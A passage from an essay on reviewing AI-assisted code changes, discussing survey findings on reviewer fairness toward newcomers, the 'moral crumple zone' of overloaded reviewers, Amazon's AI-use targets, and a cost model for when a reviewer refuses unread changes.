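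Respondents considered stricter treatment fairer as a response to a lack of effort or evidence than as a response to the use of AI itself. Of the 128 people whose comments on effort the researchers could classify, 57% said they give more time and explanation to submitters who visibly put in work. About 45% said that changes with little visible human work turn reviewing into something like an audit, and 17% said the same standards should apply whatever tools the author used.

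This could disadvantage newcomers, whose effort is harder to recognise. Respondents mostly wanted to give them a chance. When they suspected a newcomer of submitting careless AI output, 55.6% would ask for a demonstration of understanding, and only 12.6% would close pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output. Far more respondents rated a professional response to feedback as highly influential (82.4%) than an active GitHub profile (23.4%). The researchers define fairness as a clear way back into review after a refusal, which doesn't require treating everyone identically.

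Closing pull requests is nevertheless the most common countermeasure in written project policies, according to research the paper cites. Projects with long queues may have to be harsher than individual reviewers would like, or respondents may have described themselves as more patient than they are. The answers are all self-reported, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey also can't show whether changes with a named owner contain fewer faults.

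### Forty approvals in a day

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its builders, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A reviewer could end up in this position if the shop grew and she had 40 approvals due in a day, each for 150 lines. Reading them all carefully would take 30 hours. If she spent eight hours only on review, she would have 12 minutes per change and would have to read 750 lines an hour, well above the speed SmartBear recommends. In the 75 minutes the shop sets aside for review, she would have less than two minutes per change.

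If one change in 100 contains a serious fault, she will face about two of them in a five-day week. However conscientious she is, she will miss some, and her name will be on every one. She can formally reject changes but doesn't have time to find out which ones she should reject. Blaming her would also hide the most useful lesson, that somebody assigned four days' reading to one person.

That somebody is the manager, who may in turn be following a company target. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* repeats a Financial Times report, based on employees' accounts, that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. But in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo published in October to the company's engineers and their managers, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as AI use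 and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and prefers to judge people by long-term outcomes. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, also reports that the revised guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

If Amazon applies this to managers, those who push for more changes than reviewers can read should also answer for the failures that follow. But the memo says that outcomes can take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. It also says the flawed measures correlate well with results for now, so managers may keep watching them. A manager may have moved on by the time an outcome is clear, while the reviewer's name is still on the change.

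The shop could make its records fairer by letting reviewers state what they checked. If an approval reads "checked who can open an order, did not read the tests", everyone can see which risk remains. The manager could then sign for the decision to release the rest unread.

### A named owner has a reason to refuse

Defenders of named approval reply that even an overloaded reviewer behaves differently if she knows she will have to answer for the result. She can send a change back, ask for a smaller one or insist that the author explain it. If approvals carry no name, reviewers have no personal reason to do any of this.

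The reply is correct but incomplete, because the incentive depends on how easily she can refuse. Let p be the chance that an unread change contains a serious fault that she will be blamed for, c the harm to her if that happens, and r the harm to her from refusing. If she has no time to read the change and considers only her own interests, she will refuse when r is less than p × c.

Suppose p is 1% and being blamed would mean 20 hours of explanations and repairs for her. Approving the change unread then loses her 12 minutes on average. If she can refuse with a two-minute message, she is better off refusing. But if every refusal leads to a half-hour argument with her manager, she will approve. The shop could get her to refuse by threatening worse consequences, but they would have to take up more than 50 hours of her time. Making refusals easier would achieve the same result without punishing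 anyone.

If refusing a change is easy, a reviewer who answers only for faults has a reason to send back good changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* can't show how often the reviewers who put off AI-authored changes were right to do so. The shop should therefore also track how many sound changes its reviewers reject. Reviewers will find reading the most attractive choice if their working day includes enough time for it and their managers count it as work.

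Evidence from practice suggests that naming the reviewer is not enough to ensure careful review. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the number of approvals without comment per reviewer roughly doubled, even though an approval normally identifies the reviewer. The records don't show what those reviewers risked by approving or refusing, so we can't use them to test the reply directly.

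The reviewer with 40 approvals due could read ten changes carefully in a full working day and return the other 30 unread. Her manager would then have to decide whether those 30 wait or ship without review, and answer for that decision.
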